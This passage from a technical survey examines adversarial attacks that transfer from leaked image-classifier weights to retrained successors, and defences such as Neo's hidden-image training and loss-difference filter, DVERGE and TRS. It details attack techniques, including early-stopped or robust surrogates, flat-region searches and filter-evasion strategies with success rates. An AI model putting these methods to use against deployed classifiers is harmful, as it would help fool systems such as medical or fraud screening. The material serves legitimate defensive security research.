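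The best copies of the ResNet18 came from roughly epochs 20 to 40. Across the designs Miller and Vosoughi tested, the surrogates' gradients became much more similar to the targets' after epoch 30, and in many pairs they stayed similar until the end of training. Gradient alignment therefore doesn't fully explain why later copies were worse. Miller and Vosoughi also measured the curvature of the loss surface and found that it was significantly lower at the best epoch than at the end for every design.

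Their results with momentum support the idea that the search gets stuck more easily on a more curved surface. On the fully trained ResNet18, adding momentum to the attack lowered the target's accuracy from 22.4% to 15.6%. On the unfinished copy, momentum made almost no difference, presumably because there were fewer local peaks to escape.

Stopping training early did not always help. On ImageNet, unfinished MobileNetV2 surrogates were no better overall than finished ones, and the benefit disappeared for robust models. Still, a finished leaked model is evidently not always the best surrogate for attacking its successor, even when the owner trains both the same way. A thief who also obtains unfinished copies may be able to make better attacks. The unfinished weights exposed at Fireworks AI could be used this way if the result extends beyond image classifiers.

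An attacker who has only the finished model can try to smooth it. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023), Ma, Farahmand and colleagues trained the surrogate for one more epoch to match the predictions of a second, independently trained model. For a ResNet50, this reduced the average length of the gradient at attacked images from 0.453 to 0.171, and attacks made on the smoothed model transferred better. They used the original ImageNet training data, but Shan and colleagues' attacker has only a tenth as much data as the owner and would also need a suitable second model.

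### Searching for flat regions

An attacker can also look for a flat region on the leaked model's loss surface without changing that model. The earlier shift-and-tilt calculation showed that flatness helps if the successor's surface has mainly shifted sideways. In the Admix figures above, searching for a flat region roughly tripled the success rate after 400 steps, which suggests that flatness can help a great deal.

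Some of these searches measure how much the loss can change within a small neighbourhood, and others measure the largest gradient there. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such searches can settle in what they call deceptively flat regions, where steep slopes surround a small plateau. An attack that lands on the plateau appears stable on the leaked model, but a modest shift in the successor's surface could put it on a slope.

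Their attack both penalises large gradients and limits changes in the loss, and it samples the neighbourhood more widely. They made untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a budget of 16 and tried them on six other ordinary convolutional networks. The new attack succeeded 87.7% to 95.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% to 90.5% for an attack that only penalises large gradients and 69.5% to 84.5% for the reverse-perturbation attack, which only limits changes in the loss.

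These results show that the new attack works well, but they don't isolate deceptive flatness as the reason. The largest gradient within a given distance limits how much the loss can change within that distance, so a search for that gradient can miss steep slopes only if they lie further away or the sampling misses them. The researchers also added the gradients at three nearby points to the attack's direction, and this change alone made the attack much more effective, so some of the improvement may come from averaging gradients over a neighbourhood.

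The number of steps is also a poor measure of effort. The new attack took 10 steps and the reverse-perturbation attack took 400, but each of the new attack's steps calculated gradients at 80 points. An attacker can do a lot of optimisation without fitting the perturbation to one exact point if the extra work goes into testing the points around it.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, also makes the loss surface smoother. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that surrogates trained against small perturbations produced attacks that transferred better than those from ordinary surrogates, but transfer declined again with larger training perturbations. They explain this as a trade-off between smoothness, which improves quickly and then levels off, and the similarity of the surrogate's gradients to those of ordinary models, which falls steadily.

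The paper also compares many other training methods. The table shows results for CIFAR10 attacks with a budget of 8, tested on a separately trained ResNet50.

| How the surrogate was trained | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% | 39.4% |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 97.5% | 74.7% |
| The same, with a penalty on input sensitivity | 98.6% | 85.5% |
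| Strong label smoothing | 50.7% | 13.5% |
| Strong CutMix | 19.5% | 2.8% |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model towards a flat minimum over its weights, also made the loss surface over inputs smoother. Label smoothing, which trains a model to predict labels less confidently, had a similar effect on smoothness but greatly reduced transfer. They found that label smoothing and CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another, both made the model's gradients less similar to the target's. A smooth leaked model therefore helps the attacker only if its gradients still resemble the successor's.

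In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) studied adversarial training on a larger scale. They trained 36 kinds of image classifier against perturbations of size 2, on a scale of 0 to 255. To test transfer, they used four small designs as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. They made untargeted attacks with a budget of 16 on 2,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower means better transfer.

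| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks made on robust surrogates worked better against both robust and non-robust targets, and the advantage was much larger against robust ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different models to rely on the same visible features, such as an animal's head or legs. An attack on those features should therefore work on many robust models.

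The 13.2% figure somewhat exaggerates the effect, because robust models of these kinds classified only about 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly. The attacks were also eight times as large as those used in training. Even so, they lost much of their strength in transfer. Direct PGD attacks with a budget of only 5 reduced the large robust models' accuracy to about 6% to 13%, so the transferred attacks needed about three times the budget to do similar damage.

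Robust surrogates helped Awad and colleagues attack ordinary models, whereas Zheng and colleagues had found that they contributed little. The strength of the adversarial training may explain the difference. Awad and colleagues trained their surrogates with small perturbations, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues found most useful to an attacker.

### When the leaked model is itself smooth or robust

These results are a problem for an owner who used adversarial training to make the leaked model robust and plans to train its successor the same way. Such training makes direct attacks harder, but after a leak it may give the attacker an unusually good surrogate, as stronger regularisation made Demontis and colleagues' linear classifiers better surrogates.

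A successor may resist old attacks better if it is trained by a different method from the leaked model. In Awad and colleagues' test, robust targets kept 48.1% accuracy against attacks from ordinary surrogates but only 13.2% against attacks from robust ones. An owner whose ordinary model leaked could therefore benefit from training a robust successor. If a robust model leaked, an ordinary successor might resist the old attacks better than another robust one, but it would lack a robust model's protection against direct attacks if it leaked too. The surrogates and targets in this test differed in size and often in design, so the figures may not apply exactly to a retrained version of the same model.

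How adversarial training affects the loss difference is harder to predict. If retraining mainly shifts the loss surface sideways, a smooth surface should make the difference smaller, and the old attacks would be harder to detect as well as more likely to work. But adversarial training also changes which features a model learns, and Shan and colleagues didn't use it for the versions they tested with their filter. Their finding that stronger attacks are easier to detect may therefore not hold for adversarially trained models.

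## Whether the loss difference can expose an attack

An owner who can't stop old attacks from working on the successor may still be able to recognise them. Shan and colleagues built a system called Neo to do this. Neo trains successors to have different loss surfaces from the leaked versions, and uses a filter to check every input for the loss difference that a transferred attack should produce. The filter depends on this training because, if two versions had nearly identical loss surfaces, the difference would be too small to detect.

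### Training versions on hidden images

The owner trains each version from scratch with the same architecture and task images, but adds images from hidden distributions, one for each label. In Shan and colleagues' example, a CIFAR10 classifier also learns from photographs of stop signs. The owner gives these photographs an existing label, such as "truck", and uses a different traffic sign for that label when training the next version.

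In symbols, the owner looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in X_{\text{task}}} \ell(F_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{l} \sum_{x\in X^{l}_{\text{hidden}}} \ell(F_\theta(x), l)$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss. The second sum treats each image from the hidden distribution of label $l$ as an example of $l$, for every label $l$. The number $\lambda$ determines how much the hidden images count. An attacker who knows the procedure but not the hidden images can't use the procedure to reproduce the successor's loss surface.

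If the same hidden images appeared under several labels in one version, the model would be trained on contradictory labels. But a later version can reuse the images under a different label, which helps with tasks that have 1,000 labels or more.

Collecting so many sets of images by hand would be impractical, so Shan and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. Their GAN was trained on photographs of celebrities and turned 512 numbers into a face. For each hidden distribution, they picked a random centre, with every coordinate between −0.5 and 0.5, and drew lists of numbers around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. Similar lists produce similar faces, so the faces in each distribution resemble one another.

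One of the four test tasks was face recognition, so its hidden images were not really unrelated to the task. This seems to have done no harm, since Neo's versions correctly recognised 99.3% of ordinary faces, against 99.5% for a standard model. On the other three tasks, the hidden images lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

The filter can detect attacks even when the two versions' hidden images are fairly similar. Shan and colleagues moved the centres of two hidden distributions apart and found that the filter caught over 98% of attacks once the coordinates differed by a total of more than 0.4, out of a possible 512. They estimate that the generator can supply at least $2^{512}$ usable distributions.

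Spread evenly over 512 coordinates, a total of 0.4 is less than 0.001 for each, which is negligible next to a standard deviation of 0.3. Two such sets of faces would be almost statistically indistinguishable, so the misalignment might come largely from the particular faces drawn or from other randomness in training. The filter caught some attacks even when the two versions shared their hidden distributions, training data and starting weights. Shan and colleagues attribute this to rounding differences in the graphics processors, which made the two trained models slightly different. The filter's success rate rose steeply once the hidden distributions differed, so changing the hidden images seems to help, but their content may matter less than the design suggests.

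A further step deals with an attacker who tries to avoid the hidden images' influence. A classifier trained as above tends to represent task images and hidden images in separate regions of its inner layers. An attacker could then steer a perturbation towards the region for ordinary images and away from whatever is specific to that version. Neo therefore adds a *soft nearest neighbour loss* to the training objective, which draws the two kinds of image together. If $h_i$ is the list of numbers that an inner layer produces for input $i$, the term is

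$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2}}$$

The fraction is the share of an input's neighbours that have its label, with closer neighbours weighted more heavily. The term is low when every input is surrounded by others with the same label. If the owner has labelled some faces "mole", training moves them closer to the real photographs of moles.

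### A ratio of confidences

Suppose that $i$ versions have leaked and the owner now runs version $i+1$. For each incoming image $x$, Neo takes the label $y$ that the successor outputs and runs the same image through every leaked version. It then finds the largest loss difference:

$$\Delta_{\max}(x) = \max_{j=1,\dots,i}\big[\ell(F_{i+1}(x), y) - \ell(F_j(x), y)\big]$$

Neo uses the maximum because the owner doesn't know which leaked versions the attacker used. If the maximum reaches a threshold $T$, Neo flags the image as a possible attack.

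To set the threshold, the owner calculates $\Delta_{\max}$ for ordinary validation images and picks a percentile, such as the 95th for a false-positive rate of 5%. The owner repeats this after each leak because adding a version can raise the maximum but not lower it. In practice, Shan and colleagues found that the threshold changed little.

As with a single leaked version, this is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

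$$\Delta_{\max}(x) = \ln\frac{\max_j p_j}{p_{i+1}}$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that version $j$ gives to the successor's label. At a threshold of 0.5, Neo flags an image if any leaked version gives that label at least $e^{0.5}$ (about 1.65) times the probability that the successor gives it.

Suppose the successor gives a photograph a probability of 0.40 for "melanoma", and three leaked versions give it 0.45, 0.98 and 0.50. The ratios are about 1.1, 2.5 and 1.3. The second is well above 1.65, so Neo flags the photograph. This high ratio also suggests that the attacker worked from the second leaked version.

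No probability can exceed 1, so at this threshold Neo can't flag an image if the successor's confidence is above 1/1.65, or 0.61. An attack that transfers that well gets through, whatever the leaked versions output. So does the attack in the first mole example, to which the leaked model gave 0.95 and the successor 0.70, because the ratio is only 1.36. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary images:

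| Threshold | Ratio needed for a flag | Highest successor confidence that Neo can flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.37 |

The same limit applies to ordinary images, so false alarms occur only when the successor is fairly unsure and an older version was more confident. In a medical service, the flagged images would often show borderline lesions. An insurer might want a doctor to look at those anyway, in which case the false alarms would do little harm. But a service that rejected every flagged image would fail most often on its hardest cases.

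The filter ignores attacks that don't transfer, because their loss difference is negative. To find these failed attempts, an owner can look for images that the versions classify differently.

### Results after one leak

Without the filter, 86.6% of attacks worked on the next version. With the filter set to a 5% false-positive rate, Neo caught at least 99.3% of attacks on every task after a single leak, whether the attacker used PGD, CW or EAD. At a 1% false-positive rate, it still caught at least 98.9%.

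The usefulness of a flag also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are attacks made on the leaked version. At the 5% setting, Neo would flag about 99 attacks and 495 ordinary photographs, so five out of six flags would be false alarms. At the 1% setting, it would flag about 99 of each, so half the flags would be false alarms. An owner who faces few attacks would probably prefer the stricter setting after one leak, since it would catch nearly as many attacks.

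Work before Neo had already explored the idea that an attack carries traces of the model it was made on. *Sitatapatra* (2019) built a different secret polynomial into each of several models and found that attacks could often be attributed to the model used to make them. The researchers trained a support vector machine on 5,000 attacked images and tested it on 10,000 others. Large, coarse attacks were easiest to trace, which fits with Neo's better results against attacks with larger budgets. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) proposes tracing for a seller who gives each buyer a different copy of a model. If the seller keeps a record of the copies, they could trace an attack to the buyer's copy it was made on, which might deter some buyers from attacking.

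### Repeated leaks

An attacker who steals several successive versions of a model can run an ensemble attack on all of them. The resulting adversarial examples should overfit less to each version and lose less of their effectiveness on the next one.

Shan and colleagues measured the loss difference on CIFAR10 with PGD. It fell from 1.62 to 0.60 as the number of leaked versions rose from one to seven. If a leaked version gives the label a probability of 1, the successor gives it 0.20 with one leaked version and 0.55 with seven. With seven leaked versions, the filter caught 81% of attacks.

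The drop closely matches a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$, since 1.62 divided by $\sqrt{7}$ is 0.61. Yao and colleagues' theory has a term that shrinks at this rate, but that term is part of an upper bound and doesn't predict the actual loss. Two values are also too few to establish a trend.

Neo's number of breaches recoverable (NBR) is the number of leaks it can withstand while keeping the attacks' success rate at or below 20%. After seven leaks on CIFAR10, its filter catches 81% of PGD attacks, so at most 19% succeed, just under the limit. This fits the average NBR of 7.1 for that case, the low end of a range that reached 10.9. Shan and colleagues suggest that CIFAR10's small images leave an attack less room to overfit. They give the NBR for CW on CIFAR10 as 9.1 in one place and 9.7 in another, but their later results use 9.1 as the starting point.

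The score depends heavily on how many false alarms the owner accepts. Against PGD, Shan and colleagues report an NBR of at least 4.1 with no false alarms and 7.0 at a false-positive rate of 4%. An owner who accepts no false alarms can therefore expect to recover from about three fewer leaks.

It also depends on the choice of 20% as the limit. Shan and colleagues justify this partly by noting that classifiers for datasets such as CIFAR10 and ImageNet often mislabel close to 20% of ordinary images. Their own ImageNet models mislabelled 22%, but their CIFAR10 models mislabelled only 9%. They also point out that an attacker with a success rate below 20% would need at least five attempts on average. That may not deter someone who submits many insurance claims, although four flagged photographs from the same clinic would give the insurer a good reason to investigate.

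Neo's advantage over the earlier *trapdoor* defence shows how much ensemble attacks matter. The trapdoor defence trains a model so that attacks on it tend to take on a known pattern, which the owner can look for. When Shan and colleagues gave each version its own trapdoor, the defence survived only 0.9 to 1.6 leaks. They explain that an ensemble attack favours features shared by all the leaked versions and so avoids trapdoors that belong to just one. Neo's hidden images also differ between versions, but they seem to affect the loss surface more broadly, so an attacker needs many more versions to average out their effects.

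### Attacks designed to avoid the filter

An attacker who knows about the filter has to make a perturbation that suits the leaked versions well enough to transfer, but not so well that they become much more confident than the successor. Shan and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. They assumed that the attacker had Neo's full design, including the image generator, but not the hidden images. The table compares the number of leaks Neo survived against these attacks with the number it survived against ordinary ones.

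| What the attacker changed | Leaks survived |
|---|---|
| Random distortions of the image during the search | 0.4 to 1.0 fewer |
| A weaker search method | Still at least 6.2 |
| Lower confidence on the leaked versions | Between 0.8 fewer and 0.2 more |
| A position away from the minimum | Less than 1 fewer |
| Leaked versions, partly erased and retrained | As few as 5.5 |
| New copies that imitate the leaked versions | Up to 1.6 fewer |
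| Leaked versions, retrained to forget their hidden images | 0.8 to 1.7 fewer on three tasks, 0.8 more on skin cancer |

The attacks in the first four rows are designed to fit the leaked versions less closely. They reduced the number of leaks the defence could withstand by at most about one, mainly because they transferred poorly. Shan and colleagues argue that the hidden images shift the loss surface in a direction the attacker can't predict. Moving the attack away from the leaked version's minimum would help only if the move happened to be in the same direction as the shift, and there are a great many possible directions.

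Another attack was designed to make the altered image resemble an ordinary image of the target label in the model's inner layers, so that the leaked versions' confidence would look normal. Fewer than 32% of these attacks transferred, and Neo caught 92% of those that did. The attacks were apparently still overfitted to the leaked model's early layers.

The last three rows change the model instead of the attack, so that the perturbation overfits the attacker's own copy. This worked better and lowered the NBR by up to 1.7. But Neo recognises attacks made on a copy that stays close to the leaked version, and attacks don't transfer if the copy differs too much. Partly erasing and retraining the leaked versions was therefore most effective at a moderate level, and Neo recovered its usual score when the changes were larger. For skin cancer and ImageNet, fewer than 2% of attacks transferred from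 copies that imitated the leaked versions.

A small drop in NBR can hide a large gain for the attacker, because the score doesn't reflect success rates below 20%. When the attacker moved the perturbation away from the minimum, fewer than 36% of attacks transferred, but 37% of those got past the filter, so up to about 13% succeeded overall. That is below the 20% limit but far above the rate of under 1% for ordinary attacks after a single leak. With weaker search methods on CIFAR10, 37% of attacks transferred and Neo missed about 30% of those, so about 11% succeeded. An attacker who can make ten attempts might find either rate good enough.

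Shan and colleagues mostly tested one change at a time, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks probably exist. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes an earlier defence against model inversion, an attack that tries to reconstruct a model's training data. The defence had passed its designers' tests against changes to several of the attack's settings, but they hadn't tried two of those changes together, and the combination exposed a weakness. Neo could have a similar weakness, since Shan and colleagues report no test that combines a change to the attack with a change to the model.

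### If the attacker has more data

In all these tests the attacker has only 10% as much data as the owner, which Shan and colleagues consider too little to train a good model from scratch. The attacker therefore has to build every copy from a leaked version, so attacks on the copies still tend to overfit the leaked versions.

An attacker with enough data wouldn't face this constraint. Suppose the attacker trained several new versions by Neo's own method, with different hidden images, and fitted a perturbation to those alone. The perturbation would not be overfitted to the leaked version. If the leaked version and its successor came from the same procedure, each would be equally likely to give the attack the lower loss, and the average loss difference between them would be zero. The filter might still flag some of these attacks, because it takes the largest of several differences and confidence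 could vary more on attacked images than on ordinary ones.

Shan and colleagues didn't test this case. The Gmail file-type classifier suggests it deserves attention, because attackers with plenty of similar files could train their own versions and almost match a direct attack. Neo therefore probably works best for owners with scarce, private data, such as hospitals with images of rare diseases. It may work much less well for models trained on public data, or after a breach that exposes the training data along with the weights. Shan and colleagues have the owner move the data to an offline server, but only after detecting the first breach.

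Leaked weights would then matter less to the attacker, who could mount the same attack without them. Shan and colleagues leave such attacks to other defences and intend Neo to work alongside those defences.

### The cost of keeping leaked versions

Neo has to keep every leaked version running beside the successor to calculate the loss differences, so an attacker who first breaks in after six earlier leaks obtains all seven versions at once. This doesn't lower the NBR, which is already calculated for an attacker who has every leaked version. But each breach weakens the protection against every attacker, including those who had no part in earlier ones.

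Each leak also increases the computation needed to classify an input. On one graphics processor, a CIFAR10 classification took 5 milliseconds before any leak and 35 after seven. For ImageNet, the time rose from 13 to 91 milliseconds. These delays are short enough for many services, and running the versions in parallel on several processors would reduce them. But the total computation would stay the same, and a company with a much larger model might find it too expensive to run eight copies for every input.

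Shan and colleagues considered a filter that wouldn't need the old versions. It would search the successor's loss surface for a minimum near each input and measure how far above that minimum the input lies, which would be closer to measuring the optimality gap itself. They rejected it because it requires many gradient calculations for every input and assumes that minimum losses are similar across versions, which may not be true. The search could also find lower losses near ordinary images, since an attacker can usually lower a label's loss from almost any starting point.

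### Tests since 2022

No independent team appears to have published a re-test of Neo or an attack that breaks it. The closest is a later study by Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original. They write that attacks on Neo's versions still transfer at rates of up to 90%, and that the filter becomes less effective as more versions leak. They say their own experiments confirm this.

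Ding and colleagues also tried Neo's filter on CIFAR10 versions whose hidden data they had chosen to reduce transfer. For the eighth version, after seven leaks, the filter stopped about 70% of the ensemble attacks that would otherwise have worked, lowering their success rate from 75.2% to 22.5%. The two defenses evidently complement each other, since neither would have achieved this alone.

The 22.5% figure is, however, slightly above the 20% limit, and Ding and colleagues report that Neo did considerably worse with its original, randomly chosen hidden images. In their test, the original system would therefore no longer have counted as recovered after seven leaks, whereas its published average on this task was 7.1. Different budgets or thresholds could account for this modest disagreement. Ding and colleagues also counted only attacks that had already worked on at least one leaked version,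 which raises the success rate somewhat. An owner would still be wise to treat seven leaks as an optimistic estimate for CIFAR10.

In *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure*, Shin, Yun and Bae (2026) address the problem without using the loss difference. They keep the leaked model's weights and insert a small module after its first activation layer. They train the module on attacks made on the leaked model, so that it learns to undo their effects before they reach the deeper layers. After another leak, they reset the module and retrain it using only about 5% of the original training data.

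The repaired version of one CIFAR10 model correctly classified 90.4% of ordinary images and 84.8% of images altered by standard attacks on the leaked model. Against attacks designed to transfer well, it classified 80.0% correctly. The method avoids running every old version, and it corrects attacked images instead of just flagging them. However, the successor shares nearly all its weights with the leaked model, so its protection depends on a small module that an attacker might be able to approximate. Shin and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training, not with Neo, and measured accuracy under attack instead of the number of leaks survived, so their results don't show which of the two systems an owner should prefer.

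No published attack has broken Neo, but this is only weak evidence that it is secure, because few people seem to have tried. Shan and colleagues cite a 2020 study that defeated 13 published defences with an attack tailored to each. Those attacks had full access to the target model, while Neo's attacker lacks the successor's weights, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Neo. But the attacker has everything else about the system except the hidden images and most of the training data, and nobody outside the original group has reported how much an experienced adversary could do with that.

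## Whether versions can be trained to resist each other's attacks

Neo lets most old attacks fool the successor and relies on a filter to catch them. An owner could instead try to train a successor that the old attacks don't fool. Before Neo, researchers had worked on a similar problem for groups of models that vote on each input. They wanted an attack on one member to fail on the others, so that the others would outvote the fooled member. Training models together for this purpose is called *disjoint training*. An owner could deploy one member of such a group and keep the rest offline as replacements.

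### Giving each model different weaknesses

If retrained models share weaknesses because they learn the same faint patterns, each needs to learn different ones. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this. Suppose a group of models includes A and B, and the training set includes photographs of a mole and a melanoma.

1. Alter the mole photograph, within a budget, until one of A's inner layers responds to it almost as it does to the melanoma.
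2. Train B to label the altered photograph "mole".
3. Swap the models' roles, and repeat for every pair of models and for the rest of the training set.

This teaches B not to rely on the faint patterns that A associates with melanoma. B can still use other faint patterns, so it loses less accuracy than it would in adversarial training. On unaltered CIFAR10 images, a group of three DVERGE models was 91.3% accurate, while an ordinary group was 93.9% accurate and an adversarially trained group was 77.2% accurate.

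Among three models trained with DVERGE, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one model also fooled another. An earlier method trained its models to have different gradients, but more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of the three models.

Larger groups were less reliable. When Yang and colleagues trained five models with the setting that had worked best for three, 79% of attacks on the second model fooled the fourth. They don't explain this, and they use a gentler setting for five models in their main tests. The data may contain too few distinct patterns for each model to have its own. An owner who didn't test each pair could deploy a successor with little protection.

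DVERGE also works less well against an attacker who can train models the same way. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, a group of three DVERGE models withstood every attack on 51.0% of images if the attacker used ordinary models to make the attacks. This fell to 23.8% when the attacker used other groups trained with DVERGE.

### Keeping gradients apart across a neighbourhood

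For a very small budget, the share of an attack's effect that survives equals the gradient alignment, so an alignment of zero should stop the attack. *TRS* (2021) explains why it may not. If the loss surfaces are strongly curved, two gradients can be at right angles at the original photograph and line up a short distance away, where the attack ends. TRS training therefore adds two penalties for each pair of models $F$ and $G$:

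$$\lambda_a \left|\cos(\nabla \ell_F, \nabla \ell_G)\right| + \lambda_b \max_{\lVert \hat{x}-x \rVert_\infty \leq r} \big(\lVert\nabla \ell_F(\hat{x})\rVert + \lVert\nabla \ell_G(\hat{x})\rVert\big)$$

The first term pushes the gradients towards right angles. Its absolute value prevents training from making them point in opposite directions, in which case a small change to the image that raised one model's loss would lower the other's. The second term flattens the loss surfaces at the steepest point within a distance $r$ of the training image.

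The second term was essential. Under PGD attacks with a budget of 0.01, a CIFAR10 group trained with only the alignment penalty classified no images correctly. Flattening the surfaces only at the training images raised accuracy to 15.7%, and the full method raised it to 50.5%. However, the attacker in this test had every model's weights. Flatter surfaces make each model harder to attack directly, so the improvement doesn't show how much less the attacks transferred.

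*TRS* also proves an upper limit on the probability that a targeted attack fools both models:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \leq \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on ordinary images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model gives the target label on an unaltered image. $B$ is the largest gradient length, $S$ is the largest alignment between the two models' gradients, and $\beta$ caps how quickly the gradients change. The limit is lower when the gradients are less aligned or change more slowly.

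The formula applies only if the denominator is positive, which excludes the attacks that matter most. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can lower the loss by at most $\epsilon B$. If an attack brings the target label's loss close to zero, $\epsilon B$ must be at least roughly $\ell_{\min}$, which makes the denominator negative. PGD attacks usually bring the loss on the leaked version that low, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

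### Disjoint models as replacements

Abdelnabi and Fritz's *What's in the box?!* (2021) takes a more direct approach. According to Shan and colleagues, the method trains each model in a set on single-step attacks made on the others. Shan's team tried using this method and TRS to produce replacement versions, deploying one model at a time. They also tried a variant of the 2021 method in which each version had its own combination of architecture and training algorithm.

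| Method | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 images | Leaks survived, across four tasks and three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TRS | 84% | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Abdelnabi and Fritz | 86% | 0.2 to 1.7 |
| The same, with varied designs | 88% | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Neo, with its filter | 91% | 7.1 to 10.9 |

Each disjoint method survived fewer than two leaks on average and was less accurate than Neo on ordinary images. Varying the designs produced an average change of about zero across the twelve combinations of task and attack, though Shan and colleagues describe a slight improvement.

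The comparison is somewhat unfair to disjoint training, because only Neo had a filter. Without the filter, most attacks worked on Neo's next version, so Neo would usually have failed after the first leak. The disjoint methods evidently reduced transfer more than Neo's random hidden images did, but not enough to withstand repeated leaks. The comparison also leaves out DVERGE, whose low transfer rates among three models suggest it might withstand at least one leak on CIFAR10.

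Another practical drawback of disjoint training is that the owner has to choose the number of versions in advance. Ding and colleagues point out that these methods offer no way to add another version once training ends. Their own method produces versions one at a time.

### One hidden point in two dimensions

Neo picks its hidden images at random. Ding and colleagues asked whether an owner could reduce transfer by choosing them carefully. They began with a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a point on a plane, and the model is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two labels with a straight line. The training points for "mole" fill a circle of radius 1 on the left, and those for "melanoma" fill an equal circle on the right. In their worked example, the centres are 100 units to either side of the middle.

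The SVM draws its boundary halfway between the closest parts of the two groups, at right angles to the shortest line joining them. Here the boundary is vertical and runs through the middle. If the owner adds one hidden point at the exact middle and labels it "melanoma", the gap between the groups runs from −99 to 0, and the boundary moves to −49.5. A hidden point above or below the horizontal axis also tilts the boundary. Ding and colleagues prove that a single point anywhere in a large area between the circles determines the whole boundary.

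Changing the random seed has no effect, because the SVM has only one best boundary for a given set of training points.

The *attackable region* $R$ of a version contains every point that is really a mole but that the version labels "melanoma". Transfer from version 1 to version 2 is a ratio of areas:

$$T_{1\to2} = \frac{\text{area}(R_1 \cap R_2)}{\text{area}(R_1)}$$

If version 1's region has an area of 60 and version 2's region covers 15 of it, transfer is 25%. In this model, the attacker's perturbations have no size limit, and every point in version 1's region counts equally.

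The regions have area only if the true labels differ slightly from what a straight line can represent. In the worked example, points up to 0.1 units left of the middle are melanomas, points up to 0.1 units right of it are moles, and everything further right is a melanoma.

Transfer is zero if the two boundaries slope in opposite directions and cross more than 0.1 units right of the middle. The region where both versions output "melanoma" is then a wedge that opens to the right from the crossing point. Every point in the wedge really is a melanoma, so no mole can fool both versions. An owner can arrange this by placing one hidden point above the axis and its mirror image below it. Two points placed at random have a 50% chance of landing on the same side of the axis, and transfer is high when they do.

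### A bound for longer sequences

After several leaks, the attacker can use any point that fools at least one old version. Ding and colleagues define transfer as the share of this combined region that also fools the next version. They construct a sequence of versions in which the first two boundaries are mirror images. Later boundaries alternate between the same two slopes, each shifted slightly. They prove an upper bound on transfer that rises with the planned number of versions.

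| Versions planned | Bound in the main text | Bound from the formula in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The main text's last two figures appear to be one row out, since the formula gives 0.37 for eight versions and 0.40 for ten.

Even the correct figures are optimistic, because they are calculated for an attacker who chooses evenly from the combined region. In the eight-version sequence, about 17% of the region that fools any of versions 1 to 6 also fools version 7. But version 7 has the same slope as version 5, and by the same formula its attackable region covers 66% of version 5's. An attacker who noticed the alternating slopes could use only points that fool version 5 and succeed far more often than the bound implies.

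### Choosing from 50 candidates

For deep networks, Ding and colleagues replace the plane with the features from an inner layer of an ordinary classifier. They select an image at the edge of a class and multiply its features by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, which moves the point further from the class. They then alter 2,000 artificial images, with no limit on the size of the change, until their features lie close to that point. These become the hidden images for one label, and by default they equal 20% of that label's training images in number.

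The owner trains 50 candidates this way, each with a different hidden point. After a leak, the owner makes PGD attacks on all the leaked versions together, tries them on the remaining candidates and deploys the candidate they fool least often. This method is greedy because it picks the best next version without planning for later leaks.

The theory extends from linear classifiers to deep networks mostly by analogy. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that real features may not be arranged as their proofs require. The positions of the hidden points determine how much attacks transfer in the SVM, but in deep networks, three measures of the distance between hidden points had no meaningful correlation with transfer. The theory suggests that good hidden points exist, but the owner has to find them by trial and error.

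The search still produced much better versions than random hidden images did. In sequences of eight versions, attacks made on one fooled another 19% of the time on CIFAR10, 13% on skin cancer and 2% on faces. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, except on skin cancer, where it rose from 88.7% to 90.5%, perhaps because the extra images helped with a small dataset.

Much of the improvement may come from how the hidden images are made, and less from the final choice among candidates. Ding and colleagues took one CIFAR10 candidate with low average transfer and tested attacks made on it against the other 49. The transfer rate was below 40% for all 49 and below 20% for 25 of them. This may be because hidden images near a label's features work like the trapdoors described earlier. A targeted attack on one version may drift towards that version's hidden images, which are irrelevant to the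 next version.

### Attacks on several versions at once

Low transfer between single versions didn't protect the owner for long. The table shows how often ensemble attacks on all the earlier CIFAR10 versions fooled the next one. The attacker submitted only attacks that had already fooled at least one leaked version.

| Leaked versions | Success on the next version | Success with Neo's filter |
|---|---|---|
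| 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% |
| 4 | 51% | 20% |
| 5 | 61% | 25% |
| 6 | 71% | 25% |
| 7 | 75.2% | 22.5% |

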